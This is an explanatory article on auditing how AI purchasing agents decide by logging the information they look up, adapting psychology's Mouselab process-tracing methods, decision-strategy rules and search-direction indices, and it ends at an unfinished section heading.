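# Auditing how AI agents choose by logging the information they inspect

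## What an inspection log is and where the method comes from

An inspection log is an ordered record of the information a decision maker looked up before choosing. Psychologists have kept such records of people since the 1970s, first with boards of concealed values and later with a computer program called Mouselab. An auditor can keep the same kind of record for an AI agent that picks a product or supplier on someone's behalf.

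Suppose a company asks an agent to choose among four suppliers of the same part, and tells it that price matters most, then rating, then delivery time, then warranty. An agent in this sense is a language model that runs in a loop, taking an action, receiving the result and going on to the next action until the task is finished. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that the surrounding software carries out, such as a query to a supplier database. The results go into the context window, the stretch of text that the model can take into account at one time. Between calls the model may also produce reasoning tokens, words or parts of words that serve as its working before it acts or answers. If each tool call returns one fact about one supplier, the log might look like this:

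| Step | Information requested | Value returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Price of supplier A | $41 |
| 2 | Price of supplier B | $45 |
| 3 | Price of supplier C | $51 |
| 4 | Price of supplier D | $47 |
| 5 | Rating of supplier A | 4.1 |
| 6 | Rating of supplier B | 4.3 |
| 7 | Agent chooses supplier A | |

Each supplier is an option, and price, rating, delivery time and warranty are the attributes. The value of one attribute for one option is a cell, so this choice has sixteen cells. The agent made six look-ups that returned six cells, a coverage of 37.5%. It compared all the prices, then the ratings of the two cheapest suppliers, and bought without checking delivery time or warranty, which no one could tell from the answer "supplier A" alone.

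### Five decision strategies

A decision strategy is a rule that says what to look up, when to stop and which option to take. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) compares ten such rules, written as computer programs. Five of the ten appear often in research on choice. They are easiest to follow if every value is first converted to a score where higher is better.

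Under the weighted additive rule, the decision maker takes one option at a time, multiplies its score on each attribute by the importance of that attribute, and adds up the products. With weights *w* and scores *x*, an option is worth *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … over all attributes. The rule requires reading every cell, after which the decision maker stops searching and chooses the option with the highest total. The rule is compensatory, meaning that a good value on one attribute can make up for a bad value on another.

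Equal weights is the same procedure without the weights. The agent reads everything, adds up each option's raw scores, and picks the option with the highest sum. When the attributes are yes-or-no, this means counting the points in each option's favour, which researchers call tallying.

The lexicographic rule needs far less information. The decision maker reads the most important attribute for every option and chooses the option that is best on it. If options tie, the decision maker reads the second attribute for those options only. Take-the-best applies this rule to cues that differ in reliability, choosing by the most reliable cue that separates the options. An option that loses on the deciding attribute cannot make up for it on others. A softer variant, the lexicographic semi-order, treats options as tied when they differ by less than some noticeable amount, so a saving of a few cents does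 not decide a purchase.

Elimination by aspects also starts with the most important attribute, but uses it to discard every option below a cutoff. The next attribute is read only for the remaining options, and the search ends when one is left. *Contingent Decision Behavior* (Payne, 1982) points out that the procedure has a practical weakness, since it need not produce a ranking. If the chosen supplier has no stock, there may be no runner-up to fall back on.

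In satisficing, which goes back to the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, the decision maker considers one option at a time, checking its attributes against minimum levels. They reject an option at the first failure and accept the first one that passes every test. They may never open later options, so the order of the list can determine the result.

Here are invented scores for the four suppliers, with the weights that the company attaches to each attribute:

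| Supplier | Price (0.4) | Rating (0.3) | Delivery (0.2) | Warranty (0.1) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6.9 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6.6 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6.6 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 6.0 |

With a cutoff of 5 on every attribute for the two rules that need one, and the suppliers listed from A to D, the five strategies give these results:

| Strategy | Cells read | Number of cells | Choice |
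|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted additive | All, one supplier at a time | 16 | A |
| Equal weights | All, one supplier at a time | 16 | C |
| Lexicographic | The four prices | 4 | A |
| Elimination by aspects | Four prices, then ratings and delivery times of A, B and D, then warranties of A and D | 12 | A |
| Satisficing | The four attributes of A | 4 | A |

Four of the five strategies lead to supplier A, so the choice alone doesn't show which of the four an agent used. The difference would matter to the company. If A's delivery score fell to 2 and its warranty score to 0, its weighted total would drop to 5.8, and an agent using the weighted sum would choose another supplier. A lexicographic agent would still buy from A because it never looks at delivery or warranty scores.

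The look-ups help to distinguish the candidate rules. In this example, an agent using the weighted additive rule reads sixteen cells, and one using the lexicographic rule reads four. A satisficing agent also reads four, but they are all in one supplier's row, whereas the lexicographic agent reads down the price column. Psychologists call reading along a row option-wise search and reading down a column attribute-wise search, and they have measures of how closely a log fits either pattern. But the weighted additive and equal-weights rules can leave identical logs, and in this example only the choice distinguishes them.

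Real logs are also messier than the textbook rules. The six look-ups at the beginning of this section fit none of the five strategies exactly. A strict lexicographic agent would have stopped after the four prices. An agent using a semi-order that treated A and B as tied on price would have gone on to the two ratings, but would then have chosen B, which has the better one. The look-ups do fit a mixture in which the agent drops the two most expensive suppliers and weighs price against rating for the others (5.4 for A, 5.2 for B). Payne and colleagues included a similar mixed rule, elimination down to three options or fewer followed by a weighted sum, because people in earlier studies had combined strategies in this way.

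Researchers who have only choices to work with must pick the options carefully. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, built a system in which language-model agents propose theories of human choice and design experiments to test them. To tell take-the-best, tallying and the weighted additive rule apart, the system has to construct pairs of options on which two of the theories predict different choices. After five cycles with 250 human participants in total, one of its theories was that people raise the weights to some power before adding up, which makes the three strategies versions of a single rule. An exponent near 0 gives tallying, an exponent of 1 gives the weighted additive rule, and a large exponent gives take-the-best. For the four suppliers above, every exponent greater than about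 0.72 leads to supplier A. One purchase from A is therefore very little evidence about the exponent, and an auditor who examines real purchases cannot change the suppliers' prices to make the strategies predict different choices.

### From information boards to Mouselab

Decision researchers had the same difficulty with people. They usually related the information participants received to the judgments participants made, often by regression, and read the estimated weights as a description of how participants had decided. In *Exploring predecisional behavior* (1978), Payne, Braunstein and Carroll argued that analyzing inputs and outputs was not adequate for testing theories about the process in between. They said researchers needed data on what information a person had and how the person was handling it, and recommended collecting it from what people say while deciding and what they look up.

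John Payne had already used look-ups in 1976, with an information board, a matrix of options and attributes that hid each value until the participant asked for it. His main result, as he summarised it in his 1982 review, was that participants used compensatory strategies when they faced two options, but turned to elimination by aspects or a conjunctive rule when they faced more. A conjunctive rule rejects any option that misses a minimum on any attribute. The pattern held for 17 of the 18 participants, but for only 14 of 25 in a follow-up by Payne and Braunstein. In both studies, people differed widely in whether they searched by option or by attribute. Adding attributes did not seem to change the strategy.

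Payne favoured explaining such results as a trade-off between accuracy and effort. Weighing all the information is manageable for two apartments but exhausting for twelve. On this account, people choose a strategy much as they choose an option, by considering how much effort it takes and how well it tends to work.

Mouselab moved the information board onto a computer. Payne and colleagues describe a screen with a grid of closed boxes, each hiding one value. A box opens when the participant moves the cursor into it and closes when the cursor leaves. The program records which boxes the participant opened, in what order and for how long, along with the final choice and the total time. Payne and colleagues estimate that moving the mouse between boxes takes less than a tenth of a second, so the pace of search depends mainly on how long the participant takes to decide where to look.

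In a 1988 journal article, they used the program to test whether people change strategy when circumstances change. They first ran a simulation to establish what a sensible decision maker should do. It scored each strategy's accuracy as a percentage of the weighted additive rule's improvement over random choice, and measured effort by counting elementary steps, such as reading a value or comparing two values. When the attributes differed greatly in importance, the lexicographic rule achieved about 90% of that improvement with about 40% of the effort. When the attributes were closer in importance, equal weights did better. Under a severe limit on steps, elimination by aspects was the most accurate strategy in three of the four environments, and the weighted additive rule did badly because it ran out of time before examining every option.

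Sixteen students then made forty choices each among sets of four gambles. Each gamble had four possible outcomes, whose probabilities were the same for all gambles in a set and served as attribute weights. The students had unlimited time for half of the choices and 15 seconds each for the other half. The time limit cut the average number of look-ups from 35.0 to 16.7 and the time per look-up from 0.67 to 0.49 seconds. Under the limit, students also gave a somewhat larger share of their attention to the most probable outcome. Search became slightly more attribute-wise, though this change was statistically marginal (*p* < .059).

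The figure of 35.0 look-ups is higher than the grid's twenty boxes because people without a time limit reopened boxes, presumably to refresh their memory or make a comparison. An agent has less need to do this if its earlier results are still in its context window, which is one reason to treat the number of look-ups separately from coverage when comparing agents with people.

The spread of the weights affected strategy much more clearly than the time limit did. On a scale from −1 for wholly attribute-wise search to +1 for wholly option-wise search, the average moved from −0.12 when the four probabilities were similar to −0.37 when they were very unequal. The time limit moved it only from −0.22 to −0.28. In a further experiment, ten students had 25 seconds instead of 15. They made fewer look-ups and made them faster, but the order of search did not change. Payne and colleagues suggested that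 people respond to time pressure in stages. They first speed up, then concentrate on the important information, and change strategy only when the other two are not enough. The two experiments had 26 participants in total and a marginal result at the crucial step, so the staged account is only a reasonable hypothesis. The evidence that people adapt their search to the structure of the problem is stronger, since the effect of unequal weights appeared in both experiments.

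Later researchers extended the method from single choices to planning. *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder, 2021) describes a version called Mouselab-MDP, in which the participant looks for the most rewarding path through a network of points. Each point hides a gain or a loss, and a click reveals it for a small fee. An earlier team went through such click records by hand and found 79 different strategies, so a list of five would be incomplete.

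### Process tracing for AI agents

The move from studying people to studying AI agents is recent. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, argue that task success scores are not enough to judge agents, because agents can reach the same result in very different ways. In one of their scenarios, which is similar to the supplier example, two shopping agents both recommend products that users buy. The first recommends whatever has high ratings, whether or not it suits the user, while the second works out what the user wants. Purchase figures do not reveal the difference, because users cannot check all the products they were not shown.

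They put the argument in terms of identification. Let π be an agent's policy, or how it selects actions given what it has observed. Let *M*(π) be its score and φ(π) the property an evaluator cares about, such as its decision strategy. If two policies have the same *M* but differ in φ, then *M* does not identify φ. A behavioral test adds a measure *B*, computed from the agent's recorded actions, which differs whenever φ differs. For the four suppliers, *M* might be whether the agent bought from A and *B* might be the inspection log. The log then distinguishes the lexicographic rule from the weighted sum, but not the weighted sum from equal weights. By this definition, a log is therefore a complete test for some differences in strategy but not for others.

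Cherep and colleagues call the general approach process tracing, a term from psychology. They call its goal policy inference, which means working out the objectives, constraints or rules of thumb behind a sequence of actions. People can do this by reading through an agent's actions, but the researchers consider that too slow and subjective for regular use and call for automated methods.

They argue that inspection logs would still be needed if evaluators added properties such as delivery time to the score, because several policies can also tie on a longer list of scores, and an evaluator can only add a property after discovering that it matters. They also argue that the process should matter to people who care only about results, because it is often the best evidence of what an agent's results will be once conditions change, as with the supplier whose warranty score collapses. The paper is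 a proposal, however, and its scenarios are constructed to make the point. Its evidence that strategies can be recovered from agents' actions comes from earlier experiments by the same group, in which agents' rules of thumb were sometimes brittle in ways that their payoffs did not reveal.

An inspection log shows what information a person or an agent looked up, but it doesn't prove that the information affected the choice. An agent could read all sixteen cells, one supplier after another, and then choose the supplier with the lowest price. Its log and its choice of supplier A would be the same as those of an agent that had computed the weighted sum. An auditor could tell the two agents apart only by changing some of the values and running the choice again.

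## Setting up the choice so that every look leaves a record

If the company in the supplier example pastes its table into the prompt, the agent receives all sixteen cells at once and the inspection log stays empty. The model may rely on some cells far more than others, but it makes no requests for the software to record. To get a log, an auditor has to keep the values out of the prompt and let the agent fetch them. There are several ways to do this, and each also influences the agent's search.

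### Hidden cells or ordinary pages

The nearest equivalent of Mouselab is a table of hidden cells with a tool that reveals them. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) adapted a game designed for people to this format. The agent sees a text table whose columns are baskets and whose rows are prizes, each worth a stated number of points. A question mark in each cell hides how many of that prize the basket holds, from 0 to 10. The agent calls one function to reveal cells and another to choose a basket. A basket is worth the total points of its prizes, so the points for each kind of prize act as attribute weights. Because earlier work had found that language models are sensitive to table layout, the researchers ran preliminary tests with four formats before choosing Markdown.

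Hidden cells let the auditor set the weights and know every value, including those the agent never read. But the task doesn't look much like an agent's ordinary work, so the results may not carry over to purchases on real websites.

The alternative is to record the agent on web pages. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes ABxLab, a program that sits between an agent and an online shop and can alter pages before the agent receives them. The agent starts with two product pages open in separate browser tabs. It can click, scroll, type or switch tabs, one action at a time. It receives only the part of a page that would be visible on the screen, so it has to scroll to see more, and scrolling leaves a record. The run ends when the agent puts a product in the cart or has taken ten actions.

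This is much closer to what a shopping agent does, but the record is coarser. A screenful of a product page may contain the price, the rating, the number of reviews and a list of features, and the log can only show that all of them were on the screen together. The agent also receives some information before asking for it. In a sample run from the ABxLab paper, the agent can read the titles of both tabs from the start, and one title includes the headphones' noise cancelling and 18-hour playtime. An auditor working with web pages has to check everything the agent receives at the start and mark the matching cells as given, or the log will show them as unread.

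One compromise is to show the names of the options and hide the rest. *Frontiers of Information Access Experimentation for Research and Education* (Bauer, Carterette and colleagues, 2023) summarizes a talk by Martijn Willemsen, who developed an online information board, mouselabWEB. Willemsen argued that simple click records provide too little insight into how people decide. In one of his team's studies, people saw a list of recommended films by title only, and the poster and other details appeared when they moved the cursor over a title. This let the researchers count how many recommendations each person inspected. For an agent, the same design would be a list of supplier names with a tool that returns details on request. The log would show which suppliers the agent considered, but not which of their attributes affected its choice.

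### How much one look-up returns

Suppose an agent follows the lexicographic rule and wants only the four prices. Its log depends on what the company's tools return:

| What one call returns | Calls | Cells returned | Coverage | Apparent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cell | 4 | 4 | 25% | Attribute-wise |
| One supplier's page | 4 | 16 | 100% | Option-wise |
| One attribute for all suppliers | 1 | 4 | 25% | Attribute-wise |
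| The whole table | 1 | 16 | 100% | None |

The strategy and the choice are the same in all four rows. But with supplier pages, the log looks like that of a thorough agent studying one option at a time, which is the pattern the weighted additive rule would produce. An agent can't search attribute-wise with this interface because every price comes with three values it doesn't want. A tool that returns one attribute for all suppliers creates the opposite bias. An agent that adds up each supplier's scores must first collect the prices, then the ratings, and so on, so its log will look attribute-wise.

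An auditor who wants to infer the strategy should therefore let each call return a single cell. Sixteen cells then take sixteen calls, however, and an agent may stop early because the procedure is tedious or its step limit is near. The auditor can also offer one tool for rows and another for columns, and treat the agent's choice between them as evidence. The two tools should then return similar numbers of cells. If there are four suppliers and twelve attributes, a row contains three times as many cells as a column, and an agent might prefer rows only because they return more per call.

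When the auditor has to work with existing pages, the log should list every cell that a call returned and mark that they arrived together. The auditor can then still compare coverage between agents that used the same pages, but not between a page interface and a single-cell interface, because coverage measures a different quantity in each.

The tool's description can also affect what the agent looks up. A list of the available attributes reminds the agent that warranty exists, whereas a tool that accepts free-form questions leaves the agent to think of warranty itself. In a psychology experiment on choosing mobile phones, students who saw a list of all 33 available attributes asked for an average of 6.3, and those without the list asked for 5.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment had 31 students, and a language model may react more strongly to a list it has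 just read in its prompt.

### Fees, limits and parallel calls

When look-ups are free, an agent may read everything because it needs all of it or because it has no reason to stop. A fee for each look-up gives it a reason to stop. Mouselab-MDP, the planning version of Mouselab, charges a fee for each click. According to *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* (2024), this fee stands in for the mental effort of considering a possibility and encourages people to reveal information only when they need it.

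How much an agent should read depends on the fee. In most versions of the basket game, the fee is 2 points per cell revealed. Random choice earns 150 points and optimal play earns 183.64 after fees, which is 33.64 more. Opening all 30 cells of the largest table incurs 60 points in fees, so an agent that reads everything can lose more in fees than it gains from a better choice. An auditor can use these benchmarks to compare the agent's net score with what it could have earned.

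Fees have problems of their own. In the game, 30 points were worth one cent, but an agent has no use for the cent, so a fee affects it only to the extent that it follows the instruction to score well. Uneven fees also direct the search. In one test with the basket game, Cherep and colleagues charged 3 points per cell for most prizes and 1 point for a prize they had picked at random. An agent that mostly opened that prize's cells might have done so because of the lower fee. An auditor who wants to know which attributes an agent considers important should therefore charge the same for all of them. Ordinary interfaces can also direct the search without any explicit fee, for instance if the price appears after one call and the warranty is in a document that takes three calls to reach.

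A limit on the number of calls is simpler, but the auditor learns less from it about when the agent would choose to stop. An agent that reaches the limit might have wanted to continue, and one that expects to reach it may change its strategy from the start. The auditor should record the limit and whether the agent knew about it.

Many agents can also send several tool calls in one turn. These parallel calls have no meaningful order, because the agent requested all the cells before seeing any results. The log may still list supplier A before supplier B, but that only reflects how the software recorded the calls. Parallel calls can still be informative, since four price requests in one turn show that the agent wanted to compare prices. But if an agent makes sixteen requests in one turn, there is no sequence or stopping point to analyze.

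Forbidding parallel calls gives a clean sequence of calls, as in Mouselab, where a person can open only one box at a time. But it may change the behavior of an agent that normally sends its requests in groups. In an audit of an agent already in use, it's better to leave parallel calls on if the company uses them, and to treat each group as an unordered set. In an experiment meant to identify the decision strategy, the auditor should switch them off.

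### How the recording method changes the search

A recording method can change the behavior it records. In the 1990s, two decision researchers compared Mouselab with an eye tracker, which follows a person's gaze across a screen where all the values are visible. Participants chose among apartments and among gambles. The two methods gave significantly different results on ten measures, including the choices themselves. With the eye tracker, people were faster, looked at more cells in total and returned to cells more often, but examined a smaller share of the available information. Their search was also more variable and somewhat more attribute-wise. The researchers attributed the more systematic search under Mouselab to the time it takes to acquire each value, since opening a box requires a hand movement rather than just a glance.

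A later experiment, in which students chose between mobile phones, confirmed part of this. Students took 36.7 seconds per choice with Mouselab and 20.4 seconds with eye tracking. On average, they opened cells 22 times with Mouselab and looked at cells 42 times with eye tracking. Repeat looks made up 27% of the total with Mouselab and 57% with eye tracking. But students examined about the same number of different cells (15.5 and 16.7), and the direction of their search did not differ significantly. Mouselab's effect on speed and rereading therefore seems well established, while its effect on the direction of search is less certain. The experiment had usable search data from only 20 students, because the eye tracker could not be calibrated reliably for the other seven.

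Looking up a cell takes an agent more steps than reading a table in the prompt, because it must decide to make each call and each call takes another turn. An agent that would have used every attribute in a visible table may ask for only two when it has to fetch each cell, and its choice may change as a result. To check for this, the auditor can give the agent the same suppliers in both forms, many times each. If it chooses supplier A in 80% of runs with the visible table and 55% with hidden cells, the recording method has altered the decision, and the log records a process that the agent might not use elsewhere.

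Instructions can distort the search even more directly. The ABxLab prompt contains the sentence "You should visit every tab and collect information explicitly in your memory." It also includes a warning to avoid redundant actions, because repeating an action reduces the agent's chance of success. An agent that follows these instructions will open every product page and rarely return to one, so its log cannot show whether it would have considered both products or gone back to check a price without them. The instructions are reasonable for ABxLab, which tests what affects the choice once an agent has seen the options, but they would be a serious flaw in an audit of search. An auditor of a working agent should use the company's own prompt. In an experiment, the auditor should describe the tools and the goal without saying how much to read.

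The prompt also tells the agent to save everything it would need if it never saw the page again, because its record of earlier steps contains only its own thoughts, actions and notes. An agent with this kind of record may return to a page for a price it didn't save, so an auditor needs to know what the agent retains before interpreting repeated visits.

### What to write down

A basic log has eight fields. Here are six lines from an invented run with the four suppliers:

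| Run | Step | Option | Attribute | Value returned | Time (s) | Tokens | Model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | A | Price | $41 | 2.1 | 64 | M-2026-09-01 |
| 12 | 2 | C | Price | $51 | 4.0 | 22 | M-2026-09-01 |
| 12 | 3 | A | Rating | 4.1 | 7.5 | 118 | M-2026-09-01 |
| 12 | 3 | B | Rating | 4.3 | 7.5 | 118 | M-2026-09-01 |
| 12 | 4 | B | Delivery | Error | 9.2 | 31 | M-2026-09-01 |
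| 12 | 5 | A | Choice | – | 13.8 | 205 | M-2026-09-01 |

The run number identifies one complete attempt at the choice, from an empty context to a decision. The step number counts the agent's turns. The two ratings share step 3 because the agent requested them in parallel, so the order of those two lines has no significance.

The option and attribute fields identify the cell. Each cell gets its own line, even if a single call returned several. The attribute names need exact definitions. If one supplier's database gives prices with shipping and another's without, two lines labeled "price" are not comparable.

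The value field should contain what the agent received, which may differ from the true value if a page was out of date. It should also record failures. In step 4 the agent asked for B's delivery time and got an error. That request doesn't count towards the coverage of four cells out of sixteen, but if the log left it out, the agent would appear to have ignored delivery time.

Time is the number of seconds from the start of the run to the request. The gap between two requests includes the wait for the first result, so an auditor who wants to measure the agent's own working time should also store when each result arrived. Tokens are the reasoning tokens the agent produced in that turn. Both lines of step 3 show the same 118 tokens, so adding up the column counts them twice and gives 558 instead of the 440 the agent produced. The model version should be the most exact identifier available, since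 a provider may change the model behind a general product name.

A separate file can hold information about the run as a whole, including the full prompt, the tool descriptions, the order of the options and attributes, and any settings that affect the model's randomness. It should also include the complete table of true values. The log only has the cells that the agent read, and an auditor needs the others to work out whether a different supplier would have been better.

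Developers have already built software for logging agents, but for other purposes. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and compares 16 of them as logging methods. It classifies these 16 by where the software records, what it records and how it captures the information.

Logging can cover the run as a whole, each call to a model or tool, and the communication between agents or components. An inspection log needs the individual calls, linked to their run. Communication matters when the main agent delegates research to other agents. If a helper reads sixteen cells and reports only "A is cheapest", the main agent has received one fact. The log should show which agent read each cell and what it passed on. Wang and colleagues found that existing methods record such exchanges less consistently than local activity.

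The survey distinguishes the context of an action, its inputs and results, measurements such as time and tokens, explicit reasoning, and permissions. The eight fields cover the inputs, results and measurements. Reasoning text is worth keeping in a separate file for comparison with the look-ups. Permissions are also worth recording, because an agent without access to the warranty database did not choose to ignore warranties. The survey found that methods record reasoning and permissions less often than inputs and outputs.

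An auditor can capture all this in two ways. Integrated instrumentation adds recording code to the agent's own software. AgentTrace, a system in the survey, wraps the agent's functions in code that stores their inputs and outputs. Boundary interception records traffic from outside, for example at a gateway that all tool calls pass through. Instrumentation has access to the agent's turns and reasoning, but it depends on the software around the agent. Interception can catch activity outside the instrumented code, but it may not show which step or agent a request came from. Few methods in the survey combine the two. An auditor who can combine them should give each call an identifier that appears in both records, which also helps to check later whether the log is complete.

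### Order, repetition and prior knowledge

If supplier A is always first in the list, an agent that opens A first may prefer A or may just start at the top, so the auditor should shuffle the suppliers between runs. The order in which an agent sees the options can also affect which one it chooses. When Cherep and colleagues gave both products in ABxLab the same rating, the choices of 13 of 17 models depended significantly on which product they viewed first.

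The order of the attributes needs shuffling too. The mobile phone researchers placed each student's most important attribute at the top of the screen and the least important at the bottom. Students opened the important attributes more often, but the researchers acknowledged that position could have exaggerated this. Four suppliers and four attributes allow 24 × 24 = 576 layouts, and a random selection is enough. The prompt may also list attributes in a particular order. "Price matters most, then rating" is a legitimate instruction about importance, but the order of a neutral list in the tool description should change from run to run.

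One run is rarely enough, because language models choose their words partly at random and the same agent may search differently the next time. In the basket game, Cherep and colleagues set temperature, which controls this randomness, to 0.2 for every model, a low value that makes runs more alike. An auditor of a working agent should keep the company's own setting. If the agent checks warranties in 30% of its runs, the auditor will probably see no check in a single run, but has only about a 3% chance of seeing none in ten. Each run should start from an empty context, since an agent that still has the previous run's results doesn't need to look anything up. Some runs should also repeat the same layout, so that the auditor can tell random variation from the effect of order.

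Even a complete log leaves out information the agent had before it started. If supplier A is well known, the model may have learned about its warranty in training and can use that information without looking it up. The log would then make the agent seem less informed than it was. Some agents also keep notes from earlier sessions. The auditor can clear these notes before each run or, if the company's agent normally uses them, save a copy and mark the cells they contain as given.

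The mobile phone researchers had the same concern about people, so in their first experiment they hid brand and model names to make students get their information from the screen. For an agent, the auditor can replace the real names with invented ones, or with plain labels like the numbers on the baskets in the game. ABxLab keeps real product names, which is more realistic but lets the agent use what it already knows about the products.

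Invented names reduce the problem but don't remove it. An agent may still assume that an expensive part comes with a long warranty, or that a supplier called "Premium Parts" has good ratings. Auditors can check for this by asking the agent, in a separate run without tools, to guess the values in the table. If its guesses are much better than chance, it can infer some of the values without reading them.

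## Inferring the decision strategy from the log

An auditor who has recorded an agent's look-ups can try to work out which decision strategy produced them. The older approach reduces each log to a few numbers and compares them with those each strategy would produce. A newer approach calculates how probable the whole sequence of look-ups would be under each strategy. With either approach, several strategies can still fit the log, so researchers have also asked people to make provisional choices during the search or to describe their rule afterwards.

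### Summary measures

Coverage is the simplest measure. An auditor can also count how many cells the agent read for each option and take the standard deviation of these counts, which is zero if the agent read the same number for every option. Decision researchers usually treat high coverage and even search as signs of a compensatory strategy, and low coverage and uneven search as signs that the decision maker was eliminating options.

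Effort per cell is the agent's working time or reasoning tokens divided by the number of cells it read. In principle, this could distinguish the weighted additive rule from equal weights, since only the weighted rule needs a multiplication for every cell. But an agent may not write out its arithmetic, and the evidence from people is discouraging. In the mobile phone experiments described earlier, the time students spent on a cell did not depend on how important they considered the attribute (Reisen, Hoffrage and Mast, 2008, *Identifying decision strategies in a consumer choice situation*).

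The best-known measure concerns the direction of search. Perkovic, Bown and Kaptan (2018), in *Systematicity of Search Index*, distinguish four kinds of transition from one look-up to the next. A decision maker can return to the same cell, move to another attribute of the same option (an option-wise transition), move to the same attribute of another option (an attribute-wise transition), or change both at once. The Payne index, which John Payne proposed in 1976, uses only the option-wise and attribute-wise transitions. If *r*ₒ and *r*ₐ are the numbers of each, the index is

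(*r*ₒ − *r*ₐ) / (*r*ₒ + *r*ₐ)

As before, −1 means wholly attribute-wise search and +1 wholly option-wise search. For the four suppliers, with the same scores and cutoffs as before, the strategies predict these patterns:

| Strategy | Coverage | Cells read for A, B, C, D | Standard deviation | Payne index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted additive or equal weights, one supplier at a time | 100% | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | +1 |
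| Weighted additive or equal weights, one attribute at a time | 100% | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | −1 |
| Lexicographic | 25% | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Elimination by aspects | 75% | 4, 3, 1, 4 | 1.2 | −1 |
| Satisficing | 25% | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1.7 | +1 |

An auditor needs to read several of these columns together. When the first attribute settles the choice, the lexicographic rule produces a perfectly even search, although it is not compensatory. Satisficing has the same index as the textbook weighted additive rule, so an auditor can tell them apart only by satisficing's low coverage and uneven search.

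The table includes the second row because attribute-wise search doesn't prove that the decision maker made no trade-offs, though researchers often treat it as proof. Reisen and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people searched attribute-wise although the weighted additive rule predicted their decisions best. These people may have kept a running total for each option and updated it with each new attribute, which takes a lot of memory for a person. But an agent whose context window holds every earlier result can read the cells in any order and add them up at the end, so the direction of search is probably weaker evidence about an agent than about a person.

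### Correcting the Payne index for chance

The Payne index also depends on the shape of the table. In a table with 3 options and 8 attributes, each cell shares its option with 7 other cells and its attribute with only 2. An agent that opens cells at random would therefore be expected to make option-wise and attribute-wise transitions in a ratio of 7 to 2, which gives an index of about (7 − 2)/(7 + 2) = 0.56. An agent that made seven option-wise transitions and three attribute-wise ones would have an index of 0.4, which is below the level expected by chance even though it looks like option-wise search.

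Böckenholt and Hynan (1994), in *Caveats on a process-tracing measure and a remedy*, examined how the index behaves under random search and proposed a replacement that measures how far a log departs from it. To derive the replacement, let *A* be the number of options, *D* the number of attributes and *N* the number of transitions of all four kinds. Suppose a random searcher picks every cell with equal probability, regardless of what it has already read. The next cell then has the same option and a different attribute with probability (*D* − 1)/*AD*, and the same attribute and a different option with probability (*A* − 1)/*AD*. Over *N* transitions, the expected value of *r*ₒ − *r*ₐ is *N*(*D* − *A*)/*AD*.

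To find the spread around this value, count each option-wise transition as +1, each attribute-wise transition as −1 and all others as 0. The variance of one transition is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean:

(*A* + *D* − 2)/*AD* − (*D* − *A*)²/(*AD*)² = [*A*²(*D* − 1) + *D*²(*A* − 1)] / (*AD*)²

Under random search the transitions are independent of each other, so the variance of the total is *N* times as large. Subtracting the expected difference from the observed one and dividing by the standard deviation gives the corrected score:

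√*N* [(*AD*/*N*)(*r*ₒ − *r*ₐ) − (*D* − *A*)] / √(*A*²(*D* − 1) + *D*²(*A* − 1))

Perkovic and colleagues reproduce this formula as the strategy measure. Random search gives an average score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. In long logs the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, so random search is unlikely to produce a score below −2 or above +2.

The correction creates a new problem, which Payne and his colleague Bettman pointed out in the year it appeared. Because the score measures the evidence against random search, it grows with the length of the log even when the pattern stays the same. In the supplier example, an agent that reads only the four prices scores −2.8, and one that reads all sixteen cells attribute by attribute scores −5.1, although neither makes any option-wise transitions. Different patterns can also receive the same score. Another agent might read the prices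 from A to D, the ratings from D back to A, the delivery times from A to D, and finally D's warranty. It would make nine attribute-wise and three option-wise transitions and also score −2.8. The Payne index is −1 for the price-only log and −0.5 for this one, so an auditor should report both the score and the index.

The formula also assumes that the random searcher can reopen cells, so, as Reisen and colleagues note, it applies only to displays in which each cell closes after the participant reads it. In their first experiment the cells stayed open, so they estimated the chance values by simulation instead. For each participant and trial, they generated 10,000 random searches that opened as many cells as the participant had, and averaged the Payne indices. The resulting chance values ranged from −0.03 to 0.62 across participants. By this standard, 22 of the 31 students searched attribute-wise,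 5 searched option-wise, and 4 were unclear. An agent that keeps earlier results in its context can likewise still see the information it has opened, so simulation without repeated look-ups is the better method for it.

### One log worked through

Consider again the agent that read the prices of suppliers A, B, C and D, then the ratings of A and B, and bought from A. Its six look-ups make five transitions. The three moves between prices are attribute-wise, and so is the move from A's rating to B's. The move from D's price to A's rating changes both the option and the attribute, so it counts towards *N* but not towards *r*ₒ or *r*ₐ. With *N* = 5, *r*ₒ = 0 and *r*ₐ = 4, the Payne index is −1. The corrected score is

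√5 × (16/5) × (0 − 4) / √96 ≈ −2.9

A searcher who picked cells at random would score this low about 0.4% of the time. The normal approximation gives 0.2%, so it is rough for a log of this length. Ruling out repeated look-ups barely changes the score, from −2.9 to −3.0.

The agent was therefore almost certainly not picking cells at random, but several rules begin with these six look-ups. Its next action would show which of them remain possible:

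| Next action | Rules that predict it |
|---|---|
| Reads C's rating | Weighted additive or equal weights, one attribute at a time |
| Reads A's delivery time | Elimination by aspects, if C and D failed on price and both ratings passed; elimination on price, then a weighted sum of all attributes for A and B |
| Chooses B | Lexicographic semi-order that treats the prices of A and B as tied |
| Chooses A | Elimination on price, then price weighed against rating; lexicographic rule with two unnecessary look-ups |

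If the agent had looked up A's delivery time next, the look-up after that would have distinguished the two rules in that row. An agent using elimination by aspects would then have looked up B's delivery time, while one calculating a weighted sum one supplier at a time would have looked up A's warranty. The agent instead chose A, which leaves the two rules in the last row, and no measure of search direction can tell them apart.

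### Comparing strategies by likelihood

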